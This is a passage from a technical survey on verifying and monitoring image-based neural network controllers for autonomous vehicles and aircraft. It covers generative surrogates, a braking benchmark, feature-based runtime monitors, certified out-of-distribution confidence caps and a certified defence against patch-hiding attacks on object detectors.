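A generative surrogate is a network that generates an image the camera might take in a given situation. Its output is r(s, w), where s is the physical state, such as the distance to a van, and w is a short list of latent variables, extra inputs that account for differences between images taken in the same state. The solver analyses f(r(s, w)), which has only a few inputs. The condition "the van is between 21 and 22 metres ahead" becomes 21 ≤ s ≤ 22, so the engineer needs no characterizer. But the solver has to analyse the surrogate and the backbone as well as the head, so the perception network has to be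 small.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used this method on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The training data were 10,000 flight simulator images covering 200 metres of one runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Two latent variables were meant to capture changes along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

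The proof divides the states into 16,384 cells and computes the range of steering commands possible in each. It shows that, for every image the generator can draw, an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small, and settles near the centreline within 16 seconds if that error is below 10 degrees.

The proof guarantees little about images the generator can't produce, and strictly speaking these include almost all real ones. The generator's only inputs are two state variables and two latent variables, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a real image will almost never lie exactly on that surface. Katz and colleagues therefore computed how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can produce. On their scale, changing one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.

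This measurement showed that one candidate generator drew only stretches of runway between the dashes. A proof based on it would have been valid but would not have covered any image with a dash. Katz and colleagues chose a better generator, but it produced odd artefacts when the latent variables were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they cut the range to ±0.8. They report that this hardly affected the distances, but the boundary of the verified set now depends partly on which images looked wrong to them.

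To cover a real image at distance δ from the surface of generated images, the proof would have to cover every image within δ of a generated one. Katz and colleagues left this extension to future work.

### What do the latent variables mean?

Unlike the state variables of a surrogate, the latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what weather corresponds to −0.8 ≤ w ≤ 0.8.

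Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to give regions of latent space a meaning by labelling them. They used a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Theirs compressed each 80-by-64-pixel greyscale image from a driving simulator to eight numbers. To describe right turns, they took the convex hull of the latent points for right-turn images and expanded it slightly in all directions. A verifier then checked that the controller steers right for every image reconstructed from a point in this polytope.

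Two controllers passed all five requirements on clean images, each in under a second. When the training images for the autoencoder varied in brightness by up to 20%, one of the controllers failed a requirement to keep its steering within a given range.

These results depend heavily on how images are labeled. The paper's formula labels an image a right turn if the controller steers right on it. If the controller wrongly steers left on a right bend, that image would go into the left-turn polytope, and no proof about the right-turn polytope would reveal the mistake. Such a proof would show only that the controller is consistent across images it already treats alike. Labeling each image by the steering angle that the simulator's autopilot recorded for it would avoid this circularity. Parameshwaran and Wang also assume that the controller gives nearly the same output on a reconstructed image as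 on the original. They aim for a difference of about 1%, which an engineer can measure on recorded images but can't prove for new ones.

Abu Zaid and colleagues give the latent region a probability instead of a label. Their generative model is a flow, an invertible network that turns a simple random distribution into images. Because the network is invertible, every image has a latent point, whereas a GAN leaves out some real images. The engineer can choose the most typical 1% or 99% of images, and the model gives a simple latent region that holds exactly that share.

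The share is a probability under the model, which may not match the world. Invertibility also requires as many latent variables as pixels, which limits the method to small images. On the 10 by 10 digits, Abu Zaid and colleagues proved a property only for part of the most typical 1%, so the proof leaves out the unusual images that matter most for safety.

### The braking benchmark

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) introduced the most developed test of surrogates, in which a car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's distance to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divided these states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A GAN generates the camera image for each distance, and the controller sets the brakes 20 times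 a second.

Their basic method failed to prove any cell safe, even with the car almost stationary and the obstacle far away. After each time step, it rounded the set of possible states up to whole cells. In the slowest row of cells, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, a fortieth of a cell. But a car at the edge of its cell can cross into the next one, so the method counted that whole cell as reachable. Repeating this error at each step extended the set of reachable cells until it included the obstacle.

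Cai and colleagues combined three time steps into one large network so that rounding happened less often, which let them prove 2,669 cells safe. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 cells, and 3,868 remained undecided. When the controller ran at 10 updates a second instead of 20, only 7.4% of cells remained undecided, although the car braked slightly worse. The slower controller was easier to verify simply because the method rounded fewer times.

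Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled the remaining cells. For each cell, they first simulated 5,000 random starts to look for a crash. If they found none, they bounded the states the car could reach at each step, splitting the cell into smaller pieces where the bounds were too loose. Where this wasn't enough, they also worked backwards from the crash and showed that the car couldn't reach any state that leads to it. They proved 6,536 cells safe, 3,774 of them with this backward analysis.

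Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the GAN with a stochastic world model, a surrogate whose latent variables are physical quantities. In the colour version of the benchmark, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They trained the model on 32-by-32-pixel frames that a driving simulator rendered during 240 short drives, with the sun fixed within each drive. They kept 50 whole drives for testing. Splitting the data frame by frame would have put near copies of the training images into the test set.

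The world model has only 28,591 parameters, and standard verifiers can bound all of its operations. The distance determines the layout of the image, while the sun's height changes how strongly each learned pattern appears. The model can therefore brighten or darken a scene easily, but it has to approximate a moving shadow by blending patterns.

| Surrogate | Verified by | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
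|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The complete result is for the older GAN, whose latent variables have no physical meaning. The colour result is easier to interpret but unfinished, since Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of its undecided cells. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. On the grayscale version, the last fifth of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 hours.

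Most of the unsafe cells result from the car's braking limit rather than from the controller. At full braking the simulated car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The same calculation across all speeds shows that a crash is unavoidable from roughly 32% of the states, while about 35% of the cells are unsafe. A cell also counts as unsafe if even one starting state within it fails.

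### Larger networks are more accurate and harder to verify

In the benchmark, one network estimates the distance from the image and a second network turns the distance and speed into a braking command. Akinwande and colleagues call the distance network a perception head, although it reads the whole image and so also contains a backbone. For the colour results in the table above, they used a convolutional network instead of the benchmark's original one, which uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. They then compared three distance networks by how many cells they could verify with each in about 10 GPU-hours.

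| Distance network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original attention network | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The two small networks are equally accurate, so the difference between 120 and 55 cells comes mainly from attention, which verifiers bound less efficiently. The original network is more than twice as accurate as either, but each cell takes almost an hour, compared with five minutes for the convolutional network. An engineer who wants the full proof soon has to install the less accurate network. Even the largest of the three is far smaller than the networks that interpret full-size camera images, and using a surrogate does not let the proof skip the backbone.

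### From the surrogate to the camera

Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system, and that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They measured the similarity instead. On the test frames, the colour world model's typical error per pixel value is about 12% of the full brightness range, compared with 19% for the benchmark's GAN. The comparison favours the world model because it trained on drives from the same collection as the test frames, whereas nobody outside the original team knows what the GAN trained on. All the frames came from a simulator, so the figures don't measure how closely either model matches a real camera.

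An error of 12% is far larger than the changes that local robustness proofs usually allow, so the real image and the drawn one are not close by that standard. The braking proof can still apply to the real car, because the car's motion depends on the image only through the estimated distance. Suppose that, at some true distance, the network's estimates on the surrogate's images range from 20.5 to 21.8 metres as the sun moves. If its estimate on the real frame is also in that range, then some height of the sun in the surrogate produces the same braking command. If this holds on every frame, the real car follows a path that the proof covers, assuming it brakes as the motion model predicts.

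An engineer can test this condition on real frames for which another instrument has measured the distance. The test gives a failure rate rather than a proof, and like the rate for a recorded box, it holds only for drives like the ones in the test.

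## Can a runtime monitor cover what the proof assumes?

Unless S comes from bounds over all possible pixel values, a new frame may have features outside it. A runtime monitor can check for this exactly on every frame, with almost no extra computation. Passing the check doesn't rule out a backbone error, because incorrect features may still lie inside S. Other monitors try to detect wrong outputs directly. In recent tests on driving data, most of these either missed many errors or raised alarms on a large share of the frames that the network handled correctly.

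### Checking the assumption and detecting the error

If S is a box over 64 features, the monitor makes 128 comparisons per frame. When all of them hold, z lies in S, and the theorem guarantees that the output is not dangerous if the characterizer reports a right bend for these features. This step requires only that every value the monitor accepts lies inside the set the solver verified, and it involves no statistics. An engineer who loosens the monitor to reduce false alarms loses the guarantee unless they repeat the proof over the larger set.

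The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the output is right. In the two-feature example, the car met a right bend with features (0.9, 0.3), which lay inside the box, and it steered left without an alarm. To catch this error directly, the monitor would have to know which way the road bends. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that a car has no such ground truth while it drives, so a monitor can only look for errors indirectly. It can compare different sensors, apply physical laws, compare successive frames or inspect the network's internal values.

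Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the two jobs separate definitions. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data, which is roughly what a check against S does. Out-of-model-scope detection looks for inputs on which the network f is wrong, meaning those outside the set

{x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. They argue that engineers want the errors, and that unfamiliar inputs are only a stand-in for them.

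One of their examples shows that detecting out-of-distribution inputs can be a poor substitute for detecting errors. An image classifier is right on 93.7% of its ordinary test images and on 80.4% of the same images after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose a perfect out-of-distribution detector receives equal numbers of both and rejects every brightened image and no others. It rejects 46% of the correct answers, because the classifier is still right on most brightened images. It also accepts 24% of the errors, because those happen on ordinary images.

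Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors in 54 combinations of network and data, and concluded that very good out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety. They also found that monitors improve when engineers build them only from training images the network classifies correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training data often contain images the network misclassifies. Leaving such frames out of S as well can reduce what the proof has to cover, but a box shrinks only if a removed frame held the largest or smallest value of some feature.

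### Stored on/off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only which neurons are active. After training, they run every training image through the network. If the network classifies the image correctly, they write a 1 for each monitored neuron with a positive output and a 0 for each of the others, and store this string under the image's class.

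In operation, the monitor forms the string for the new image and compares it with those stored for the class the network predicted. It raises an alarm if every stored string differs from the new one in more than γ positions (the Hamming distance). With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each stored string makes the monitor accept 821 strings, including itself.

The monitor stores the strings in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a set of bit strings. Looking up a string takes time at most proportional to the number of neurons. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor tracks only the neurons that most influence the output.

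By construction, the monitor raises an alarm only if no correctly classified training image of the predicted class has a pattern within γ of the new image's pattern. This guarantee is certain, but it covers only similarity to the training data, not whether the prediction is right.

The team tested the monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19% of them. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

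| Tolerance γ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Errors caught | Correct images that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

With a larger tolerance γ, an alarm is more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor misses most errors. Even at γ = 2, two-thirds of alarms are for images that the network classified correctly. On traffic signs, where the team monitored only the stop sign, 4.58% of images raised an alarm at γ = 3, and the network had misclassified just over half of those. The team also applied the method to a network that identifies the car ahead for a highway pilot, but they give no rates for it.

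A set of on/off patterns is awkward to use as S. A 1 means only that the feature is positive, so the set contains arbitrarily large values, and the solver would have to rule out danger for all of them. To bound the set, the engineer would need to add an upper limit for each feature, which means using boxes again.

### Boxes around clusters of features

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) keep the range of each feature instead of a single bit. For each class, they collect the features of all correctly classified training images and group them with k-means, a standard clustering method, adding clusters until another brings little improvement. They then draw the tightest box around each cluster. In operation, the monitor accepts a prediction if the features lie in at least one box for the predicted class.

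Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor accepts every image used to build its boxes, and that every alarm is genuine once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. Nobody can confirm convergence for road scenes, and the bound of 2d/(n + 1) shows how much data it takes even to make further growth unlikely. They also note that a point inside a box need not belong to that box's class.

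The experiments used networks trained on some of the classes in four image collections and tested on images from all the classes. Bar charts show the detection and false-alarm rates, but the numbers aren't listed. Adding the test images to the boxes to imitate convergence eliminated the false alarms and often hardly changed the detection of unknown classes.

The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. Checking against stored on/off patterns was slower, and the program that built the patterns ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

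Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which are boxes with extra limits on pairs of neurons, much like the limit on z₁ − z₂ that made the two-feature proof succeed. Octagons on one layer caught fewer unknown digits than plain boxes on four layers, raised more false alarms, and took 121 seconds instead of 2. A monitor therefore benefits more from watching extra layers than from using octagons on one. The extra layers help a proof about the head very little, because a box on an earlier layer doesn't narrow S unless the solver also analyses the layers in between.

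### Boxes for wrong decisions

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds boxes around the features of known errors. For each class, the method builds one set of boxes from images that the network correctly assigned to the class and another from images that it wrongly assigned to it. The monitor accepts a new image if its features lie only in a "correct" box, returns "uncertain" if they lie in boxes of both kinds, and rejects the image otherwise.

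In the paper's worked example, a small network has two "correct" boxes for class 1, [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71], and one "wrong" box, [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]. An image with features (0.14, 0.13) falls in the first "correct" box, so the monitor accepts it. An image with features (0.58, 0.56) falls outside all three boxes, so the monitor rejects it, although nothing shows that the network is wrong there.

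By construction, the monitor never accepts an error included in its boxes, but it can accept a new one because the boxes contain only known errors.

The overlap between the two kinds of box marks feature values that right and wrong decisions may share. Wu and colleagues give two possible causes. The boxes may be too coarse, in which case smaller clusters remove the overlap. Or the network itself may mix right and wrong cases together, and then no monitor on that layer can separate them.

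Wu and colleagues tested the monitors on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier should reject. The monitors raised very few false alarms but accepted many clothing pictures. Smaller clusters reduced these misses and, in most cases, removed the overlap entirely. Wu and colleagues warn that the lack of overlap may mean little, since a cluster containing a single image overlaps with almost nothing and is useless for describing new images.

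### Monitors that tolerate small changes

Cheng's widened sets contain the features of every image within Δ of a training image, so no such image can raise an alarm, even if the small change makes the network give a wrong answer. Sets of on/off patterns can be widened in the same way, with the monitor accepting either a 0 or a 1 for any neuron whose bounds lie on both sides of the threshold.

On the race track, widening reduced false alarms, but Cheng gives no figure for the share of abnormal frames that the monitor detected.

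### Why a missed pedestrian can look like an empty road

All four designs use only the features and the predicted class, which the network computes from the features. Let x₁ be an image with a pedestrian and x₂ an image of an empty road. If g(x₁) = g(x₂), the head gives the same output for both images, and so does any such monitor, even with a better box or finer clustering. If x₂ was one of the recorded frames, a box around those frames' features accepts x₂ and therefore also accepts the pedestrian image x₁.

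The monitor can't distinguish two images whose features fall in the same box, even if the features aren't exactly equal. A backbone that turns millions of pixel values into a few dozen features has to give similar features to many different images. Training pushes apart the features of images that need different outputs, but this may have failed when a pedestrian is missed. The features may instead have changed while the head ignored the difference, in which case a monitor could detect the change. Only experiments can show how common each case is.

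Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, provide the most direct evidence, though from everyday photographs rather than driving data. Their detector finds 64.3% of the people in the test images. They added a gate after it that rejects images in which the detector has probably missed someone, and set the gate to reject 5% of the images in which the detector missed nobody. They then measured what share of the people in the accepted images the detector found.

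Three gates that measure how unusual the detector's features are raised this share only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Rejecting unusual features therefore removed almost none of the misses, as one would expect if the features look normal in most cases where the detector misses a person. Zimmermann and colleagues' own gate compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model trained without labels, and reached 84.5%.

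Some of that gain may not come from DINO, because this gate learned from labelled examples of the detector's misses and the other three had no such examples. A gate can also raise the share by rejecting crowded images, where the detector is most likely to miss someone. The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images, such as sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather, where this gate averaged 34.2% and the best of the three simpler gates averaged 32.8%.

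*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check for aircraft, which discards a prediction if the features the head relies on are absent. This can catch cases where the image looks valid but the model gives a confident output for the wrong reasons. The check suits a landing approach because a runway should be in view. On a road, the absence of pedestrian features is normal, so the same check would not reveal a missed pedestrian.

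### How well do monitors find errors on driving data?

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors of inputs, internal features and outputs, and concludes that no single monitor covers every risk. Of the 16 methods in its overview, only three are listed as detecting the network's own errors on ordinary inputs. Most of the others check for unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated inputs.

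*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor specifically for missed objects and tests it on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The monitored detector works on lidar point clouds. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or about 15%.

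The monitor computes five summary statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for every channel of the detector's early and middle layers. A small network trained on labelled misses then takes these statistics as input for the last four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. The monitor's AUROC is 0.704, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen error frame higher than a randomly chosen good frame. Guessing would give 0.5.

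An engineer can set the alarm threshold to catch more or fewer errors. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Error frames caught | Good frames that raise an alarm | Alarms per 1,000 frames | Of these, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 279 | 76 |
| 80% | 50% | 547 | 122 |
| 95% | 76% | 788 | 145 |

Yatbaz and colleagues also tested a simple distance check, which scores each frame by how far its features are from those of the nearest good training frames. This is similar to checking whether features lie in S, and its AUROC was only 0.617. The detector's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore at least one that the detector is very sure of.

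The layers nearest the output gave the weakest signal. This is a problem for a proof about the head, because the solver can only handle a late cut layer, while missed objects seem to leave clearer traces in earlier layers. An engineer can install monitors at different layers, but only the one at the cut layer checks the proof's assumption.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) reports better results for camera images. Its monitor learns how much weight to give each of four backbone layers. On KITTI, a collection of urban driving images, the monitor's AUROC was 0.84 with one detector and 0.91 with another, and it missed about a fifth of the error frames with each. With the second detector, a monitor that used only the last backbone layer had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.89, but missed only 6% of the error frames.

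On BDD100K, which is larger and more varied, Keser and Knoll's monitor missed only 3% of error frames with one of the detectors. Combined with its AUROC of 0.716, this implies a high rate of false alarms. A monitor that catches a share t of error frames and raises an alarm on a share u of good frames has an AUROC of at least t(1 − u). With t = 0.969 and an AUROC of 0.716, the monitor must raise an alarm on at least 26% of good frames.

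*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) favours combining three kinds of monitor. The first checks operating conditions such as position, speed and weather, the second looks for unfamiliar inputs, and the third looks for abnormal behaviour in the network. The first kind could raise an alarm on a foggy road even if the features stay inside S. But if any one monitor can trigger the fallback, the combination raises at least as many false alarms as the monitor that raises the most.

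### What happens after an alarm

An alarm from the check against S means that the theorem doesn't cover the current frame. The output may still be correct, but the car has to respond. Keser and Knoll name two responses: asking a human to take over, and performing a minimum-risk manoeuvre such as slowing to a stop. The alarm doesn't show whether an object was missed or where it is, so the planner can't use the alarm to steer around it.

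The response also has to come in time. At 50 km/h, the car from the braking example needs about 12.2 metres to stop if it decelerates at 7.93 m/s², as in the braking benchmark. With a stationary van 21 metres ahead, that leaves 8.8 metres, which the car covers in 0.64 seconds, enough time for 12 frames at 20 frames a second. Detecting the problem, raising the alarm and building up full brake pressure all have to fit into that time, so a driver who needs a full second to take over would be too late.

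False alarms limit how drastic the response can be, because a car that braked hard at each one would endanger the traffic behind it. At 20 frames a second, a camera produces 72,000 frames an hour, so the 1% false-alarm rate that Cheng calls unacceptable for driving would mean 720 false alarms an hour. The best race-track result, 0.125%, still gives 90 an hour, or one every 40 seconds. *TRIM*'s monitor, set to catch half of the error frames, would raise about four false alarms a second at this frame rate. *EvoEye* (2026), which compares monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software, sets its thresholds for false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. If those rates applied to single frames, the stricter setting would give a false alarm about every five seconds.

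The usual remedy is to respond only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 0.125% of frames, three in a row would happen about once every 7,000 hours. Waiting for the third alarm takes two extra frames, or a tenth of a second, during which the car travels 1.4 metres.

But successive frames look much alike, so false alarms are unlikely to be independent. If low sun pushes a feature out of its range, the feature may stay out of range for as long as the car keeps heading the same way. Suppose the 90 false alarms an hour come in runs of 20 frames. Waiting for three alarms in a row before reacting would then prevent none of the four or five runs each hour, and it would still delay the car's reaction to real problems.

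A milder response, such as slowing down or keeping a longer distance from the car ahead, makes false alarms more tolerable and gains some time if the alarm is real. The mildest is to record the frame for the developers. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest treating frequent alarms as a sign that conditions have changed and the network may need an update. The engineer can later enlarge S to include the new features and repeat the proof. Until then, the theorem gives no guarantee for those frames.

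## Can a small certified network limit the errors of a large one?

A small certified network can limit a large one's errors if a fixed rule combines their outputs so that the small network's output restricts the result, whatever the large network computes. The proof then has to cover only the small network and the rule. Researchers have used this to cap a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images and to detect objects that an attacker has hidden with a printed patch. The large network can be any size in both cases, but neither proof covers ordinary mistakes on familiar roads.

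### How a rule carries the guarantee

Suppose a small network and a large network both estimate the distance to the van ahead, and a rule combines their estimates. The rule outputs the large network's estimate if it is within 2 metres of the small network's estimate, s. Otherwise it outputs s − 2 or s + 2, whichever is closer to the large network's estimate. If s is provably within 1.5 metres of the true distance, the combined estimate is never more than 3.5 metres off, even if the large network returns random numbers.

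In the braking example, the van was 21 metres away and the large network estimated 28, so the car didn't brake. If s is 20, the rule outputs 22 metres. The time to collision is then just under 1.6 seconds, and the controller brakes.

The 1.5-metre claim is hard to prove because it covers every image of a van, and nobody has a formula for that set. The two methods below instead prove a weaker claim about the small network, one that covers only altered versions of recorded images.

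### A cap on confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class. Classifiers are often very confident about images unlike anything in their training data, which is dangerous if the planner trusts confident labels. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, present a guard against this called ProoD. A small network, the discriminator, computes the probability p that the image x belongs to the known distribution. If the large classifier gives class y the probability q(y|x), and there are K classes, the joint output is

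P(y|x) = p·q(y|x) + (1 − p)/K.

When p is 1, this is the large classifier's answer. When p is 0, it is a uniform guess over the K classes. Since q(y|x) is a probability, it is at most 1, so

P(y|x) ≤ p + (1 − p)/K = 1/K + p(K − 1)/K.

The bound no longer depends on the large classifier. With K = 10 and p certified to be at most 0.2, the joint confidence can't exceed 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28, even if the large classifier is 99.9% confident.

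The rule multiplies every class probability by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so the classes keep their order as long as p is above 0. An engineer can therefore attach a discriminator to a finished classifier without changing any of its labels, which also means the discriminator can never correct a wrong label.

### How bound propagation certifies p

The discriminator computes a score g(x) and converts it to p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). To certify an upper limit on p around an unfamiliar image, Meinke and colleagues let every pixel change by up to ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half brightness steps out of 255. They propagate these intervals through the discriminator to get an upper limit on g, and therefore on p. For example, if g is at most −1.39, p is at most 0.2.

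Interval bounds are usually loose, but here training tightens them. The training loss uses the ordinary score g for familiar images and the upper bound on g for unfamiliar ones, so training directly lowers the certified bound. The bounds are also tighter because the discriminator is shallow, with only five layers besides pooling.

In operation, the network computes p directly for each frame. The interval proof shows that slightly altering an unfamiliar image the engineer has already checked can't raise the confidence above the certified limit. It doesn't show that p will be low for a new kind of unfamiliar image, so the engineer has to rely on tests for that.

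### Results against the earlier method

ProoD's predecessor, GOOD, has no separate discriminator. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, propagated intervals through the whole classifier and trained it to keep its own confidence low around unfamiliar images. This worked well when familiar and unfamiliar images were easy to tell apart. A classifier of house numbers reached 96.3% accuracy, and its guaranteed AUROC against three collections of photographs was at least 97.3%. Guaranteed AUROC is a proved lower limit on how often a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, after the worst allowed change to the unfamiliar image.

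Bounding the whole classifier lowers accuracy on photographs because the intervals become too loose in deep networks. The table compares methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar images are photographs from other classes (CIFAR-100) and house numbers. Outlier exposure trains a network to have low confidence on unfamiliar images, but provides no certificates. The figures come from Meinke and colleagues, who retrained GOOD for the comparison.

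| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, other photographs | Guaranteed | AUROC, house numbers | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0% | 97.3% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 98.3% | 53.3% |

ProoD gives guarantees similar to GOOD's without the loss of accuracy. Actual attacks reduced outlier exposure's AUROC to below 1% on both collections, so its zeros reflect a real weakness and not just missing proofs. On larger photographs of nine types of animal, ProoD reached 97.25% accuracy and guaranteed AUROCs of 57.5% against flowers, 67.4% against aircraft and 65.7% against cars. With 100 familiar classes instead of ten, the guarantees mostly fell to around 20%.

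### From a ranking to a threshold

A planner needs a confidence threshold for accepting labels, and ProoD guarantees almost nothing at such a threshold. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of familiar images. ProoD then wrongly accepts 9.1% of the unaltered house numbers. If an attacker may alter them slightly, the proof doesn't rule out that ProoD accepts all of them, and in actual attacks it did. The guaranteed AUROC can still be 53.3% because an altered image passes the threshold if it scores higher than the 5% of familiar images with the lowest confidence.

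Part of the cause is an adjustment made after the discriminator is trained. Training treats familiar and unfamiliar images as equally common, so p tends to be low even for familiar ones, which can harm ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant to g. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by about 20. A certified limit of 0.2 on p becomes 0.83, and the cap on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85. The inequality still holds, but a cap of 0.85 gives little protection if the planner trusts labels with confidence above 0.8.

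### Familiar images and justified confidence

The certificate for ε = 0.01 doesn't cover larger changes, though an engineer can recompute it for them. When Meinke and colleagues allowed changes about three times as large, the guaranteed AUROC against other photographs fell from 46.1% to 39.2%. Fog or a different camera angle changes an image in ways that no small ε covers.

ProoD also doesn't protect familiar images. When Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) attacked familiar CIFAR-10 images in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, ProoD's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 2.7% with changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel, and to zero with changes of up to eight.

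DISTRO puts a denoising network in front of the large classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. Accuracy under the same attacks rose to 73.3% and 27.1%. The cap on confidence needed no new proof because it never depended on the classifier. DISTRO also has certificates for familiar images, but these are statistical, and each one requires running the network on 10,000 noisy copies of the image.

Even without an attacker, ProoD mislabels about 5% of ordinary test images. If the discriminator correctly recognises such an image as familiar, with p = 0.99, the joint confidence in the wrong label can be as high as 0.991. Similarly, if a classifier mistakes a pedestrian on an ordinary street for a signpost, the discriminator should still output a high p because the street is familiar, so the wrong label reaches the planner with high confidence.

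### Checking a detector for hidden objects

An object detector can fail by returning no box, which leaves no confidence to cap. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) addresses one cause of this failure, the patch hiding attack, in which someone places a printed pattern in the scene so that the detector misses an object. The system runs an ordinary detector, the base detector, alongside a smaller network that marks where objects seem to be.

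The smaller network is designed so that a patch can affect only a few of its features. Each feature depends on a square of 33 by 33 pixels, and neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,136 features of a driving image. Each feature contributes a score for every object class, and the network replaces negative scores with zero, so an attacker can reduce a feature's score for an object to zero but no lower.

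The network adds up these scores over a sliding window of 8 by 8 features and marks each location where the total for some object class is high enough. The result is a map of ones and zeros, called the objectness map. The matching step then compares this map with the base detector's boxes:

1. For each box, erase any ones inside it, because the box explains them.
2. Look for a dense cluster among the ones that remain.
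3. If there is a cluster, raise an alert. Otherwise, output the base detector's boxes unchanged.

If the base detector finds an object that the map lacks, the system keeps the detection. The small network can therefore miss many objects without making ordinary detection worse.

### The theorem and its condition

To certify an object in a recorded image, Xiang and Mittal check every allowed patch position. For each position, they set to zero the scores of all features the patch can reach, which is the worst an attacker can do, and recompute the map. The object is certified if a cluster remains inside its true box for every position. They prove that, for a certified object, DetectorGuard either detects part of the object or raises an alert, whatever the patch looks like.

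The cluster survives the attack, so the matching step finds it and raises the alert unless a box erases part of it. Any such box overlaps the object.

DetectorGuard's proof has only one condition on the base detector, which is that it finds the object correctly when there is no patch. The proof assumes nothing about how the base detector behaves once the patch is present. An engineer can check the condition only on labelled recordings, because a car that meets a patch has neither the clean image nor the object's true box. DetectorGuard runs on every frame, but the car can't tell which objects are certified.

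Covering "part of the object" is a weak requirement for braking. A box that covers only the roof of the van satisfies the theorem, but the tracking software could calculate a badly wrong distance from it. A box around a neighbouring car could also overlap a hidden pedestrian and erase the cluster that would have raised the alert.

### Certified rates on driving images

The table gives the share of all labelled objects that Xiang and Mittal could certify in 500 images from each collection, with YOLOv4 as the base detector. They set the detector to find 80% of objects in clean images, or 60% for MS COCO.

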